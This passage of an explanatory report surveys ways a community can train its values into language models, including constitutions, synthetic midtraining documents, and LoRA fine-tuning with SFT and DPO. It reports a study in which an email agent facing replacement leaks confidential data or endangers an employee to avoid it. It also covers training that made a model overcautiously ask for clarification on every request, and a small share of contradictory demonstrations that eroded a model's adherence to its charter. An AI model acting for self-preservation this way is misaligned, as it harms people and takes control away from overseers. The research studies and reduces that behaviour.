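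This suggests that a community should limit what each constitution covers. A patients' group could infer one set of rules for questions about side effects and another for messages from people who have just received a diagnosis, with about 20 pairs for each. Krishnan and colleagues suggest using several specifications this way but have not built such a system. None of their datasets came from a community with distinctive values, so 20 pairs is a promising starting point that still needs to be tested on religious or cultural norms.

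### Legible rules and tacit values

The main argument for a constitution is that members can see what they are agreeing to. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) point out in *Living constitutions* that training on preference data leaves the values unstated, whereas people can read, cite and dispute a text. A 300-word specification is short enough to read aloud at a meeting. If it contains the rule "Prefer replies that defer to family elders", someone will probably ask about medical advice, and the members can add an exception immediately. With an adapter trained on the same preference pairs, they might discover the problem only after a bad answer.

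Reading the inferred rules can also expose flaws in the judgments. Some of the constitutions that Findeis and colleagues inferred from ordinary human judgments included rules to prefer wordy or redundant answers, though the annotators probably never meant to reward wordiness. So an inferred rule may not be why anyone voted as they did, and several different constitutions may fit the same judgments equally well.

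Even a readable constitution can produce different judgments depending on how it is applied and which model applies it. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same principles in two ways, by having a model weigh them all together and by counting a separate vote for each principle. The two methods agreed only 73 percent of the time. Different models also agreed on 73 percent of the votes, while repeated runs of the same model agreed on 81 percent. A community therefore has to test its constitution with the model that will apply it, and test again if it changes models. Krishnan and colleagues warn that people may treat written rules as guarantees, which would be especially dangerous for an assistant that talks to people in a crisis.

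The main objection is that some values are tacit. A member may know at once that a joke is wrong at a funeral and still be unable to write a rule for when humor is welcome. The failure on general requests is only weak evidence for this, because those preferences were varied, which is different from being hard to express. Therapy replies seem a better test because tone matters a lot in them, and there the written rules and DPO did about equally well against the base model. But that result rests on fewer than 40 comparisons, and the original raters had scored the replies on named clinical features, so someone had already put much of the standard into words.

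Other values contradict each other once members write them down. Beltoft and colleagues, whose proposal is for national AI models, would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision keeps the minority's wording beside the majority's, with a record of who supports it and why. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, comes from a recognizable group within the community and concerns values rather than facts. In these cases, the model might present both positions, follow the majority by default or refer the question to a person. An underdetermined provision leaves the matter open until a real situation supplies the context. They have so far tested the drafting process only in a simulation. The simulated constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the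 drafting committee did not.

Members can also use the cases they have judged to find values the constitution has missed. Kuo and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their principles with their verdicts on particular cases and revise either until they match. If members stand by a verdict but can't agree on a rule that explains it, they can add the case to the retrieval store without changing the constitution.

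## Generating training data from a constitution

A constitution in the prompt affects answers only while it stays there. A community can also have a language model expand the constitution into training text, then train the base model on that text. The text can combine articles, memos or forum threads that discuss the principles with demonstrations that apply them. Members still write only a few pages and check samples of the generated text.

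### From a few pages to millions of words

If someone asked a model for "a document about our values" 40,000 times, most of the results would be near copies. The process therefore has to force variety. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, describe one version in detail. They invented a charter for assigning ships' crews to trade runs, and produced documents about it in five steps:

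1. The researchers divided the charter into 12 topics. They wrote up each topic twice, once for documents that work through a case and once for documents that describe the practice in general.
2. A planning model combined the topics with 36 settings, such as incident investigation, and 68 types of document, such as policy memos and oral histories. It proposed a title and summary for each document.
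3. Another model, with the charter in its prompt, wrote the document.
4. The same model criticized its draft and rewrote it from scratch.
5. A judge model rejected documents that misstated the charter, reasoned wrongly or invented new grounds for a decision. Programs discarded near-duplicates and any document that copied a passage from the charter.

Between 76 and 81 percent of the documents passed.

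The interpretability team at Google DeepMind used similar steps to write demonstrations for Gemini 3 Flash. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a situation in which a principle mattered, responded to it with the principle in its system prompt, and revised the response in a separate conversation. The team removed the system prompt before training so that Gemini 3 Flash would learn to respond this way without instructions. For people on a small budget, the team suggests using the best model only for criticism and rewriting.

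Suppose a community wants 41 million tokens of documents, roughly 30 million words, and a model writes each document twice. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the writing would cost about $400, not including the judge model and the training. That is probably less than the cost of members' time for 300 demonstrations, but the community needs someone who can run the process.

### Model spec midtraining

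Demonstrations don't explain why their answers are right, so a model trained on them may infer the wrong reasons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by training the model on documents that explain the reasons before training it on any demonstrations. "Model spec" is a developer's term for a constitution, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

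In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used demonstration chats in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might share these preferences because they value affordable things or because they favor American ones. The researchers wrote one spec for each explanation and generated documents from it. They trained one copy of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on each set of documents, then trained both copies on the same cheese chats. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the values less strongly.

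This is an attractive result for a community with few examples, because it suggests that a written explanation can determine what those examples teach. But Baines and colleagues found the effect much less dependable when they repeated the experiment on six models. If T is how often a model expresses the value, the documents changed what the demonstrations taught only if

T(documents and demonstrations) − T(demonstrations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

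Subtracting the separate effects matters because documents praising affordability can make a model favor cheap things even without the cheese data. Testing six models on two values gave 12 results. Seven were positive, one of them barely significant, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model showed a clear effect for American values (16 percentage points) and none for affordability. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the original data and trained each version only once, so their replication isn't exact.

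The larger experiments by Li and colleagues measured misconduct by AI agents, which is very different from measuring whether a model follows a community's values. The model worked as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced. It could then leak confidential data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The spec explained why fear of termination leads to bad judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations with no emails or tools.

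The table shows how often each model misbehaved when the demonstrations included written-out reasoning. The last column comes from a separate test that combined 41 million tokens of documents with 1,250 to 80,000 demonstrations.

| Model | Before training | Demonstrations only | Documents, then demonstrations | Demonstration data needed for similar results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% | About 40 times less |
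| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% | About 10 times less with written-out reasoning, 60 times less without |

The misconduct result has held up better than the cheese result. When Baines and colleagues tested the released models, the misconduct rates with documents and demonstrations were 3 percent for Qwen2.5 and 11 percent for Qwen3.

The reductions in the last column are harder to apply to a community. Li and colleagues trained each version only once in that test. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misconduct without the documents, so the documents help most when demonstrations are scarce. The smallest set they tried had 1,250 demonstrations, about four times what a small community might collect. A model wrote those demonstrations, and whether the method would let members get by with 30 handwritten ones instead of 300 remains untested.

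### Rules, reasons and more rules

Li and colleagues also used the misconduct test to compare three ways of writing a spec with the same five rules. One version stated only the rules, another also explained the reasons for each rule, and a third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. The amount of training text was the same for all three versions.

Reasons and subrules both reduced misconduct compared with bare rules. Reasons did more than subrules to keep a model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reasoning was 20 percent with bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with reasons. In Qwen3, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 percent.

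A constitution for a congregation might say, "Follow elders' decisions about ceremonies, because they remember how the families before us mourned." A model could infer from the reason that the rule has little to do with medicine, which it couldn't infer from "Respect elders" alone.

Reasons can also help when they appear in the demonstrations themselves. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found this in a very simple test, reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics answers with the final result in a box, but the model then boxed only 10 percent of its answers to other questions. When every training answer began with a sentence saying "I always put my final answer in" a box, the model boxed about 95 percent. An irrelevant opening sentence also raised the figure, to 63 percent, and they have no explanation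 for that.

### What documents can't do alone

The charter experiments by Baines and colleagues show how much still depends on demonstrations. The documents covered all seven charter clauses that could decide a case, but the demonstrations covered only five. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the two clauses missing from the demonstrations 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent when trained on unrelated documents. Gemma 3 27B improved only from 26 to 37 percent. The gains shrank further when the researchers replaced documents that showed someone applying the two clauses with general descriptions of them. A community should therefore include at least a few worked cases for every principle it cares about.

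A small number of contradictory demonstrations did even more damage. After training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed it 90 percent of the time when every demonstration fit both the charter and a rival aim of saving money. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations, or 2 percent, with ones that favored saving money over the charter, the model followed the charter 13 percent of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before, so a community can't find out whether training worked by asking the model what it values.

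The documents gave more protection in the misconduct test. With 2 percent of the demonstrations contradicting the spec, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 31 percent of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 65 percent if it hadn't. In a set of 300 demonstrations, 2 percent is only six, which members who disagree could easily supply. Nobody has tested whether six would be enough to cause trouble.

### The follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash

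The Google DeepMind experiment is the best evidence that the approach can work on a large commercial model. The team wrote a short list of desirable traits, generated documents and demonstrations from it, and ran four safety tests that differed from the training data. In one test, the model acted as a therapist while a simulated client tried over many turns to get it to endorse a delusion. Training on the demonstrations improved results on all four tests, with mild to significant gains. Training on the documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the gains from the demonstrations. The model's general abilities stayed about the same.

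Before it succeeded, the team spent weeks on midtraining that produced no benefit and often damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team thinks it helped to start from a model without post-training, whereas most communities would start from a post-trained one. It also had more success with a fuller traits document that explained how to weigh traits against each other and when to set one aside.

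Demonstrations also caused problems. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, the team generated many conversations in which it did. The trained model then asked for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?" Each conversation had looked reasonable on its own, but together they taught the model to treat every question as unclear.

Mixing in ordinary data helps prevent this. De la Fuente and Conmy also found that it protects a model's abilities when another model writes the demonstrations. Qwen3 32B answered about 70 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. The version that Li and colleagues had trained only on demonstrations, which Claude had written, scored 46 percent, and the version with midtraining scored 57 percent. De la Fuente and Conmy then repeated the demonstration training with about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers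 to everyday requests mixed in, nearly a quarter of the total. This version scored 69 percent and misbehaved 4 percent of the time. In a separate run, adding such answers after the main training restored the score, but the model went back to misbehaving 41 percent of the time.

### An interest group's values

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) is the closest case to a community training its values into a model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh work for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that wants AI systems to care about animals. Using a template, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write about 3,000 documents in which institutions find that considering animals' welfare leads to better results. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on these documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

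The test had 26 questions, such as whether a biologist should remove newly discovered sea creatures for study. A judge model scored each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it offered ways to reduce harm. The copy trained on documents scored 77 percent and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40 percent. But the documents contained about 27 times as much text for the model to learn from (5.12 million tokens against 0.19 million), so the difference in scores may have little to do with the form of the training data.

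Later training on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals erased most of the gain. After 2,500 such samples, the copy trained on documents scored 48 percent and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 42 percent. After 5,000, both scored 52 percent. The second copy had gained 11 points without any further training on animals, which suggests that the test partly measures skill at answering questions.

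Documents may have more lasting effects in other settings. De la Fuente and Conmy gave the Qwen3 models from Li and colleagues further harmless training. The version trained only on demonstrations lost up to 88 percent of its improvement in conduct, while the version with midtraining lost up to 39 percent. They ran the experiment once for each version.

On a separate 15-question test, models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion toward humans than models trained on documents about urban density. Brazilek and Tidmarsh welcome this effect, but another community might not want training on one value to change others.

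Their template would be a poor one for most communities to copy. It attributed findings to an institution a program picked at random from a list, so the documents taught invented research along with the value. A patients' group whose assistant cites made-up studies would be worse off than before. A community can avoid this by generating documents that discuss what its members believe and why, without inventing evidence.

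### Training text for local communities

*NileChat* (El Mekki, Atou and colleagues, 2025) used more material from the people its model was meant to serve. The goal was a small model that could use Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and reflect local culture. The team turned answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, into 1,200 descriptions of people. Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, then wrote stories, essays, reviews, blog posts and conversations from these people's points of view. Its prompts also contained local news, Wikipedia articles about the country, proverbs and dialogue from television shows.

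This produced about 2.25 million texts, or nearly 1,900 for each description. The researchers combined them with translated educational web pages and existing text, then trained Qwen2.5 3B on the mixture. Four data-center processors took 46 days to prepare the generated data and another 31 days to do the main training.

To measure values, El Mekki and colleagues asked the model survey questions and calculated what share of real respondents had chosen the same answer. For Morocco, agreement improved on every group of questions except religious values and the priority given to self-expression over security. For Egypt, the exceptions were political participation and self-expression over security. Since the descriptions and the test came from the same survey, the result shows that survey answers can influence a model through stories, but not that Moroccans would approve of the model's advice.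 The lack of improvement on religious values is also discouraging for a congregation.

A community much smaller than Egypt or Morocco, such as a congregation, can also use local sources. Newsletters, sermons, meeting minutes or a forum's archive would give the generating model real events and phrases to use, so it would invent less. The community should get permission before using anything private.

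The method also requires a generating model that writes the community's language well. El Mekki and colleagues warn that this requirement may rule out languages such as Berber. They also report that their generated texts lacked humor, sarcasm and the things people know but seldom write down. An Indigenous nation could face both problems.

### How the generating model's values get in

A constitution of a few pages can't answer every question that comes up in 40,000 documents. Suppose one of its rules is to respect elders, and the generating model writes a story about a grandfather who opposes selling the family's land. The constitution doesn't cover land, so the generating model probably has the family compromise, which is its default. If it does the same in 500 other stories, the trained model learns compromise as one of the community's values. When the constitution is in the prompt instead,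 a gap like this affects one answer at a time, and members can fix it by adding a sentence. To fix it after training, they would have to regenerate the text and train again.

The choice of generating model can affect the result. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the same template to three models. The model trained on Gemini's documents scored 46.7 percent, compared with 38.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5's documents and 37.3 percent for Grok 4 Fast's. They trained only once on each set. The judge was also the same Gemini model that wrote the first set, so it may have favored its own style.

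A judge model catches only some of these additions. Baines and colleagues could tell theirs to reject any reason not in the charter for choosing a crew, because the charter was complete, but no community's constitution is complete. A judge model can detect a document that contradicts the constitution. Where the constitution doesn't cover something, though, the judge may share the generating model's assumptions and accept the addition.

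A community could use gaps in its constitution to decide which cases members should judge. Two models from different developers could answer the same invented questions using the constitution. Where their answers conflict, the constitution probably leaves the question open, and members can decide it before any training. Agreement would be less informative, since both models may have the same default answers.

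### How many samples members should check

Members also need to read some of the finished text. If a share p of the documents is faulty, the chance of finding at least one fault in n random documents is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows how many documents give a 95 percent chance, assuming three minutes for each and readers who recognize every fault.

| Share of documents with a fault | Documents to read | Total reading time |
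|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 7.5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |

For demonstrations, checking about 150 is a reasonable minimum, given how much harm was done when 2 percent were faulty in the charter experiment. Nobody has measured a similar threshold for documents. If readers overlook half of the faults, they need to check about 300 texts. Twenty members could divide 150 texts among themselves and each finish reading in under half an hour.

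It's better to divide the sample evenly among the principles than to draw it entirely at random. If members read ten texts for each of 15 principles, and a quarter of all the texts for one principle get it wrong, they would have a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one of the faulty texts. When they find a fault, they should correct the constitution or the instructions, generate the text again and check a new sample.

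Some habits, like the requests for clarification, are harmless in any one text but appear far too often across the set, so reading texts one by one won't reveal them. The Google DeepMind team uses one model to read batches of texts and list recurring patterns, and another to count how common each pattern is. Removing the affected texts helped only partly. In one case, it reduced the share of answers that opened by validating the user's feelings from 26 to 20 percent. Members can do a simpler version by comparing 30 demonstrations side by side. A habit found in a fifth of the full set should appear in about six of them.

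## LoRA fine-tuning on the community's own examples

A community can also skip the synthetic text and train the base model directly on the cases its members have judged. As with examples in a prompt, the model can learn habits nobody has managed to write down, along with accidental features of the examples.

### What an adapter changes

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each matrix W as it is and adds a correction:

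W + (α / r) × BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 16, and α is a fixed number that scales the correction. A extracts r features from the input, and B determines what each feature adds to the output. Training changes only A and B. B normally starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

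With r = 4, A and B together have 32,768 weights, while W has 16.8 million. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with seven large matrices in each. A rank-4 adapter on all these matrices has about 10.5 million weights, or 0.13 percent of the model, and takes up about 21 megabytes.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* recommends adapting all the model's weight matrices, even when there is little data. Adapters on only the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, do worse even with the same number of trainable weights. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, should be about ten times as high as for full fine-tuning.

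Researchers have not settled how closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* cites research in which a well-configured adapter performed as well as full fine-tuning with about two thirds of the computation. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to recognize when two questions mean the same thing. Full fine-tuning reached 89.9 percent accuracy and LoRA 87.7 percent. That study used 283,000 training examples. With 300, the choice of examples would probably matter more than a 2.2-point gap.

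### When 300 examples can train 10 million weights

A rank-4 adapter trained on 300 examples has about 35,000 trainable weights per example. In ordinary statistics, a formula with far more adjustable numbers than data points tends to overfit, meaning it reproduces the data but fails on new cases.

Fine-tuning often avoids this because it starts from a model that already gives sensible answers and changes it only a little. Three passes through 300 examples, in batches of eight, make about 114 updates. Each update moves the adapter in a direction calculated from its batch, so training covers very few of the ways 10.5 million weights could change. If many examples show the same behavior, such as deferring to elders about ceremonies, their effects add up, while the quirks of individual examples partly cancel out.

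Too many passes remove this protection. Once the model has learned the common pattern, it can reduce its training error further only by memorizing individual examples. Feng and Yang observed this when they fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on different amounts of data:

| Training examples | Passes | Loss on training examples | Loss on held-out examples | Accuracy on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
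| 2,830 | 40 | 0.033 | 0.770 | 78.7% |
| 28,300 | 15 | 0.123 | 0.403 | 83.9% |
| 283,000 | 8 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 88.7% |

The loss is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. A model that always gave each of two answers a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.693. With 2,830 examples, GPT-2 had a higher loss than that on new cases, even though it was right 79 percent of the time, because it was very confident in some of its mistakes. New examples helped more than repeating old ones. In about the same training time, two passes through 283,000 examples gave 86.8 percent accuracy, compared with 83.3 percent for ten passes through 28,300.

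### What SFT and DPO train the model to do

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses demonstrations. For a prompt x and an answer y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L(SFT) = −log π(y | x) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model assigns. Training lowers the loss by making each token of the demonstration more likely, given the tokens before it. The formula gives every token the same weight, so a greeting counts as much as an equally long phrase that expresses the community's values. If those values show in only ten words of a 100-word answer, most of the training concerns something else.

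Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses preference pairs. It builds on the formula for selection given at the start, in which p and q are an answer's probabilities before and after training, R is its reward and β limits how far the model moves. Rearranging that formula gives the difference in reward between a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b:

R(a) − R(b) = β × (log [q(a) / p(a)] − log [q(b) / p(b)])

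DPO assumes that people choose a over b with probability σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

L(DPO) = −log σ(β × (log [q(a) / p(a)] − log [q(b) / p(b)]))

Before training, q equals p, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. With the common setting β = 0.1, σ reaches 0.9 only when the odds of a over b have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Because token probabilities multiply, making each token in a 130-token answer 18 percent more likely is enough.

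The DPO loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the preferred and rejected answers. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further, and the model may end up writing something else. This is one reason developers usually run SFT on good answers before DPO.

A community should try several values of β. In theory, a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point, but Bhatia and colleagues report the opposite in their experiments.

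### PALMS and LIMA

The idea that a few dozen texts can shift a model's values goes back to an early OpenAI experiment on GPT-3. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison wrote down a position on each of eight sensitive topics and hired a professional writer to answer 80 questions. Seventy questions covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten covered topics on which the model had done badly. One was "What makes a person beautiful?", and the writer answered that standards of beauty differ between people and cultures.

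The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters on these texts. Raters who didn't know which model had written an answer then scored it from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the positions. The fine-tuned models scored higher on every topic, and the largest models improved most. Some gains were modest. The average score rose from 2.98 to 3.40 on sexual activity and from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Thirty-four of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set, so the models had learned more than the specific answers. On tests of general abilities, most scores stayed within 1 percent of the original.

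These results probably overstate what 80 texts would do for a community today. GPT-3 had no post-training, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to answer questions in a measured way, which current base models already do. The positions in the texts, such as opposing violence and discrimination, were also common in the pretraining data. Solaiman and Dennison based the size of the dataset on trial runs in which punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question at all mostly stopped improving at around 60 examples. They did not measure how many examples the values themselves required.

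They also found that the quality of the training answers mattered. One of the researchers had written an earlier set herself, and the model trained on it gave poorer and apparently more biased responses than the model trained on the professional's set.

LIMA applied the same idea to general helpfulness in 2023. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, without preference training. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43 percent of the time. The original training set contained only single exchanges, and adding 30 longer conversations raised the share of excellent replies in such conversations from 45 to 76 percent. Thirty examples can apparently bring out an ability the model already has, though holding a conversation is a much more common ability than giving advice based on a particular congregation's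 values.

### Recent results with small datasets

Feng and Yang also tried DPO on a few dozen to a few hundred preference pairs. They first trained GPT-2 on Shakespeare's sonnets with SFT, then built each pair from Shakespeare's continuation of a sonnet and one the model had written. The score, from 0 to 100, measured how many short runs of letters the model's new continuations shared with the originals. Training on 65 pairs raised the score by 0.28, and training on 97 raised it by 0.19. Scores for repeated samples from a single model varied by about as much, so neither gain is convincing.

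Training on 325 pairs, built from only 65 prompts with five rejected continuations each, brought no gain. A community that adds more rejected replies to the same cases may see no gain either. However, the model was GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and the task was imitating sonnets, which is a poor stand-in for following values.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing values in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*. They trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on dilemmas between opposing preferences, such as taking risks and avoiding them. Accuracy began to level off at about 1,000 examples, which they used as their standard amount. Their method trains a model on both sides of each dilemma, with the prompt stating which side to take. It did better than training on one side, but the advantage disappeared when they cut the data to around 650 examples. The prompt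 always stated the preference, so learning an unstated one could take more data.

The kind of example can matter as much as the number. Bhatia and colleagues first found that SFT set a model's stances and that preference training on common datasets hardly changed them. To find out why, they had a model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. DPO on these pairs raised a small Llama model's average probability of supporting immigration by 53 percentage points, whereas DPO on a standard dataset had moved no stance on immigration by more than 12 points. When they reversed the pairs to favor opposition, the model moved only part of the way toward opposing immigration, which they attribute to how rarely it had done so before. A community whose preferred answers are ones the model rarely gives by default should therefore start with demonstrations and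 use preference pairs afterward.

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and DPO. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten values and put each into several survey questions, which produced 16,000 training examples. For each value, they trained a LoRA adapter to give that value's statements the lowest rating while keeping the model's usual ratings for everything else. They then asked the models to judge real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. With SFT, judgments moved in the expected direction by an average of 5 to 19 points, depending on the model. With DPO on the same statements, the average ranged from −4 to 1.

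Conformity was an exception. The models rated it lower in the survey, but all three moved slightly the wrong way in their judgments of the disputes. Nie and colleagues found that statements about taking action carried over better than statements about restraint or deference. A congregation that values deference may need examples of what a deferential person does, such as asking an elder before setting a date.

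### Effects on other values

Training on one value usually changes others too. The largest measurement of this dates from October 2026. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work. They trained separate copies of four models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. Each copy saw either 4,000 preference pairs or 5,000 synthetic demonstrations. The researchers then tested it on scenarios in which two values conflicted. If a model's adherence to a value was a before training and a′ afterward, the shift was

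(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if adherence rose, and (a′ − a) / a if it fell

A rise from 0.60 to 0.76 counts as 0.4 because it closes 40 percent of the gap to perfect adherence. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 counts as −0.25.

Training Qwen3 8B with DPO produced an average shift of 0.33 on the intended value. The average shift on the other values, ignoring direction, was 0.18, more than half the intended shift. In the worst case, the model lost 79 percent of its adherence to another value. Part of the 0.18 may be a general effect of preference training, since the comparison was with the model before any DPO.

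Members can't predict these side effects by reading a list of their values. Similarity between two values' written descriptions had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much training on one affected the other. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it acted on each value correlated more strongly (0.45), but measuring that requires open weights and technical skill. The pattern of side effects was similar across models and training methods (average correlation 0.76), so a problem found in one model is worth checking for in another. A community's 300 examples would probably cause smaller shifts than 4,000 pairs, both in the value it wants and in the others.

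In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained rank-4 LoRA adapters with DPO on 15 traits, using between 637 and 66,509 pairs for each. Training on positive traits made the models safer, but training on any trait made them sound more human and made them more likely to validate and flatter the user. The pairs came from existing preference datasets, and an answer that shows more empathy or curiosity is often also more agreeable.

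Narrow training can also change behavior far outside its subject, as it did in the models trained on insecure code. Liu and colleagues review work in which training on good traits improved behavior broadly, but they also cite an experiment in which models trained to be warmer made substantially more factual errors. Arora and colleagues note that the experiment's tests included medical questions. A patients' group that trains its assistant for warmth should therefore check the assistant's medical accuracy before and after training.

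Training on one-sided examples can make a model worse at taking the other side when asked. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on one side of their dilemmas, its accuracy on that side rose from 48 to 85 percent, but its accuracy when prompted for the other side fell from 64 to 35 percent. Training on both sides raised accuracy to 88 percent on the first side and 82 percent on the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, one-sided SFT raised accuracy on the other side from 55 to 64 percent.

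### Safeguards for a small training set

Mixing in general data is the best-supported precaution. In experiments by de la Fuente and Conmy, adding a model's own answers to everyday requests preserved its scientific knowledge. For a set of 300 examples, a similar proportion would be about 100 ordinary requests, such as recipes and spelling questions, with the base model's usual answers. Members should first read these answers to check that they find them acceptable. Nie and colleagues similarly kept the model's usual ratings for the values they didn't want to change.

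Early stopping limits memorization. The community sets aside some examples, saves a copy of the adapter after each pass and keeps the copy that does best on the held-out examples. It should judge the answers as well as the loss. During LIMA's training, the loss on held-out text rose while the answers improved, so Zhou and colleagues chose the stopping point by judging answers to 50 held-out prompts. In the sonnet experiments, the best results came after two to four passes, except with the 325 pairs, where the model did best before any DPO.

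The community should also train several adapters with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting values of A and the order of the examples, and both can affect the result. If three runs that differ only in seed vary by eight points in adherence, a five-point gain from a new setting could be due to chance. A run on 300 short examples should take minutes on rented hardware. Feng and Yang tested each sonnet model with 20 seeds, but these varied only the text it generated, so their results don't show how much a second training run would have differed.

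Testing the model on topics left out of training is the most direct way to tell whether it has learned a value or only a set of verdicts. A congregation could leave out every question about funerals and then test on those questions. If adherence improves on weddings but not on funerals, the model hasn't learned what the two have in common. Wang and colleagues found that training on one kind of dilemma did not carry over well to other kinds, while training on several kinds gave more even results. With 300 examples, ten on each of 30 topics are therefore probably better than 100 on each of three.

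Solaiman and Dennison added their ten targeted questions after seeing where the model did badly. A community can do the same by training on 150 examples first, then choosing the next 50 from the topics where the model still fails. It will then need separate cases for the final test, because the cases used to find those failures have influenced the training.

### How the size of the base model matters

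Larger models responded more strongly to the 80 texts in PALMS. Solaiman and Dennison suggest that the number of examples needed should fall steadily as models grow, but they gave every model the same 80 texts, so they did not test this. A larger model was probably trained on more writing that expresses the community's values, so fine-tuning on the community's examples can draw on more of what the model has already learned.

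Recent results are less consistent. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, one-sided SFT raised accuracy on the trained side by 37 points in Qwen2.5 3B but only 12 in Qwen2.5 7B, which had started 10 points higher. Side effects also persisted in larger models. Liu and colleagues found that training Olmo 3 with DPO on single values shifted its other values in nearly the same pattern at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.93.

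The 2025 and 2026 experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, but communities can now rent the hardware to fine-tune models many times that size. A larger model might need fewer examples, or it might need more if its stronger defaults are harder to shift. A community can get some idea of which is true by training a small and a large model from the same family on the same 150 examples, then on all 300, and comparing how much each improves with the second 150.

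## Using other groups' data to need less of one's own

An adapter has to learn a community's preferences entirely from that community's own examples. Research on personalization, which fits models to individual users, suggests a way to reduce the number of examples needed. If people's preferences are mostly different mixtures of the same few qualities, such as warmth, brevity or respect for tradition, researchers can identify those qualities from other people's judgments. A new group then needs only enough examples to estimate how much each quality matters to it.

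### Preferences as a weighted sum

The starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, the 1952 formula that DPO uses to turn the rewards of two replies, r(a) and r(b), into the probability that someone prefers one of them:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent.

An ordinary reward model uses a single r for everyone. The personalized version gives each group its own:

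r(a) = w₁φ₁(a) + w₂φ₂(a) + … + w_Bφ_B(a)

Each of the features φ₁ to φ_B (phi) scores one quality of a reply. All groups share these features, but each group has its own weights, w₁ to w_B.

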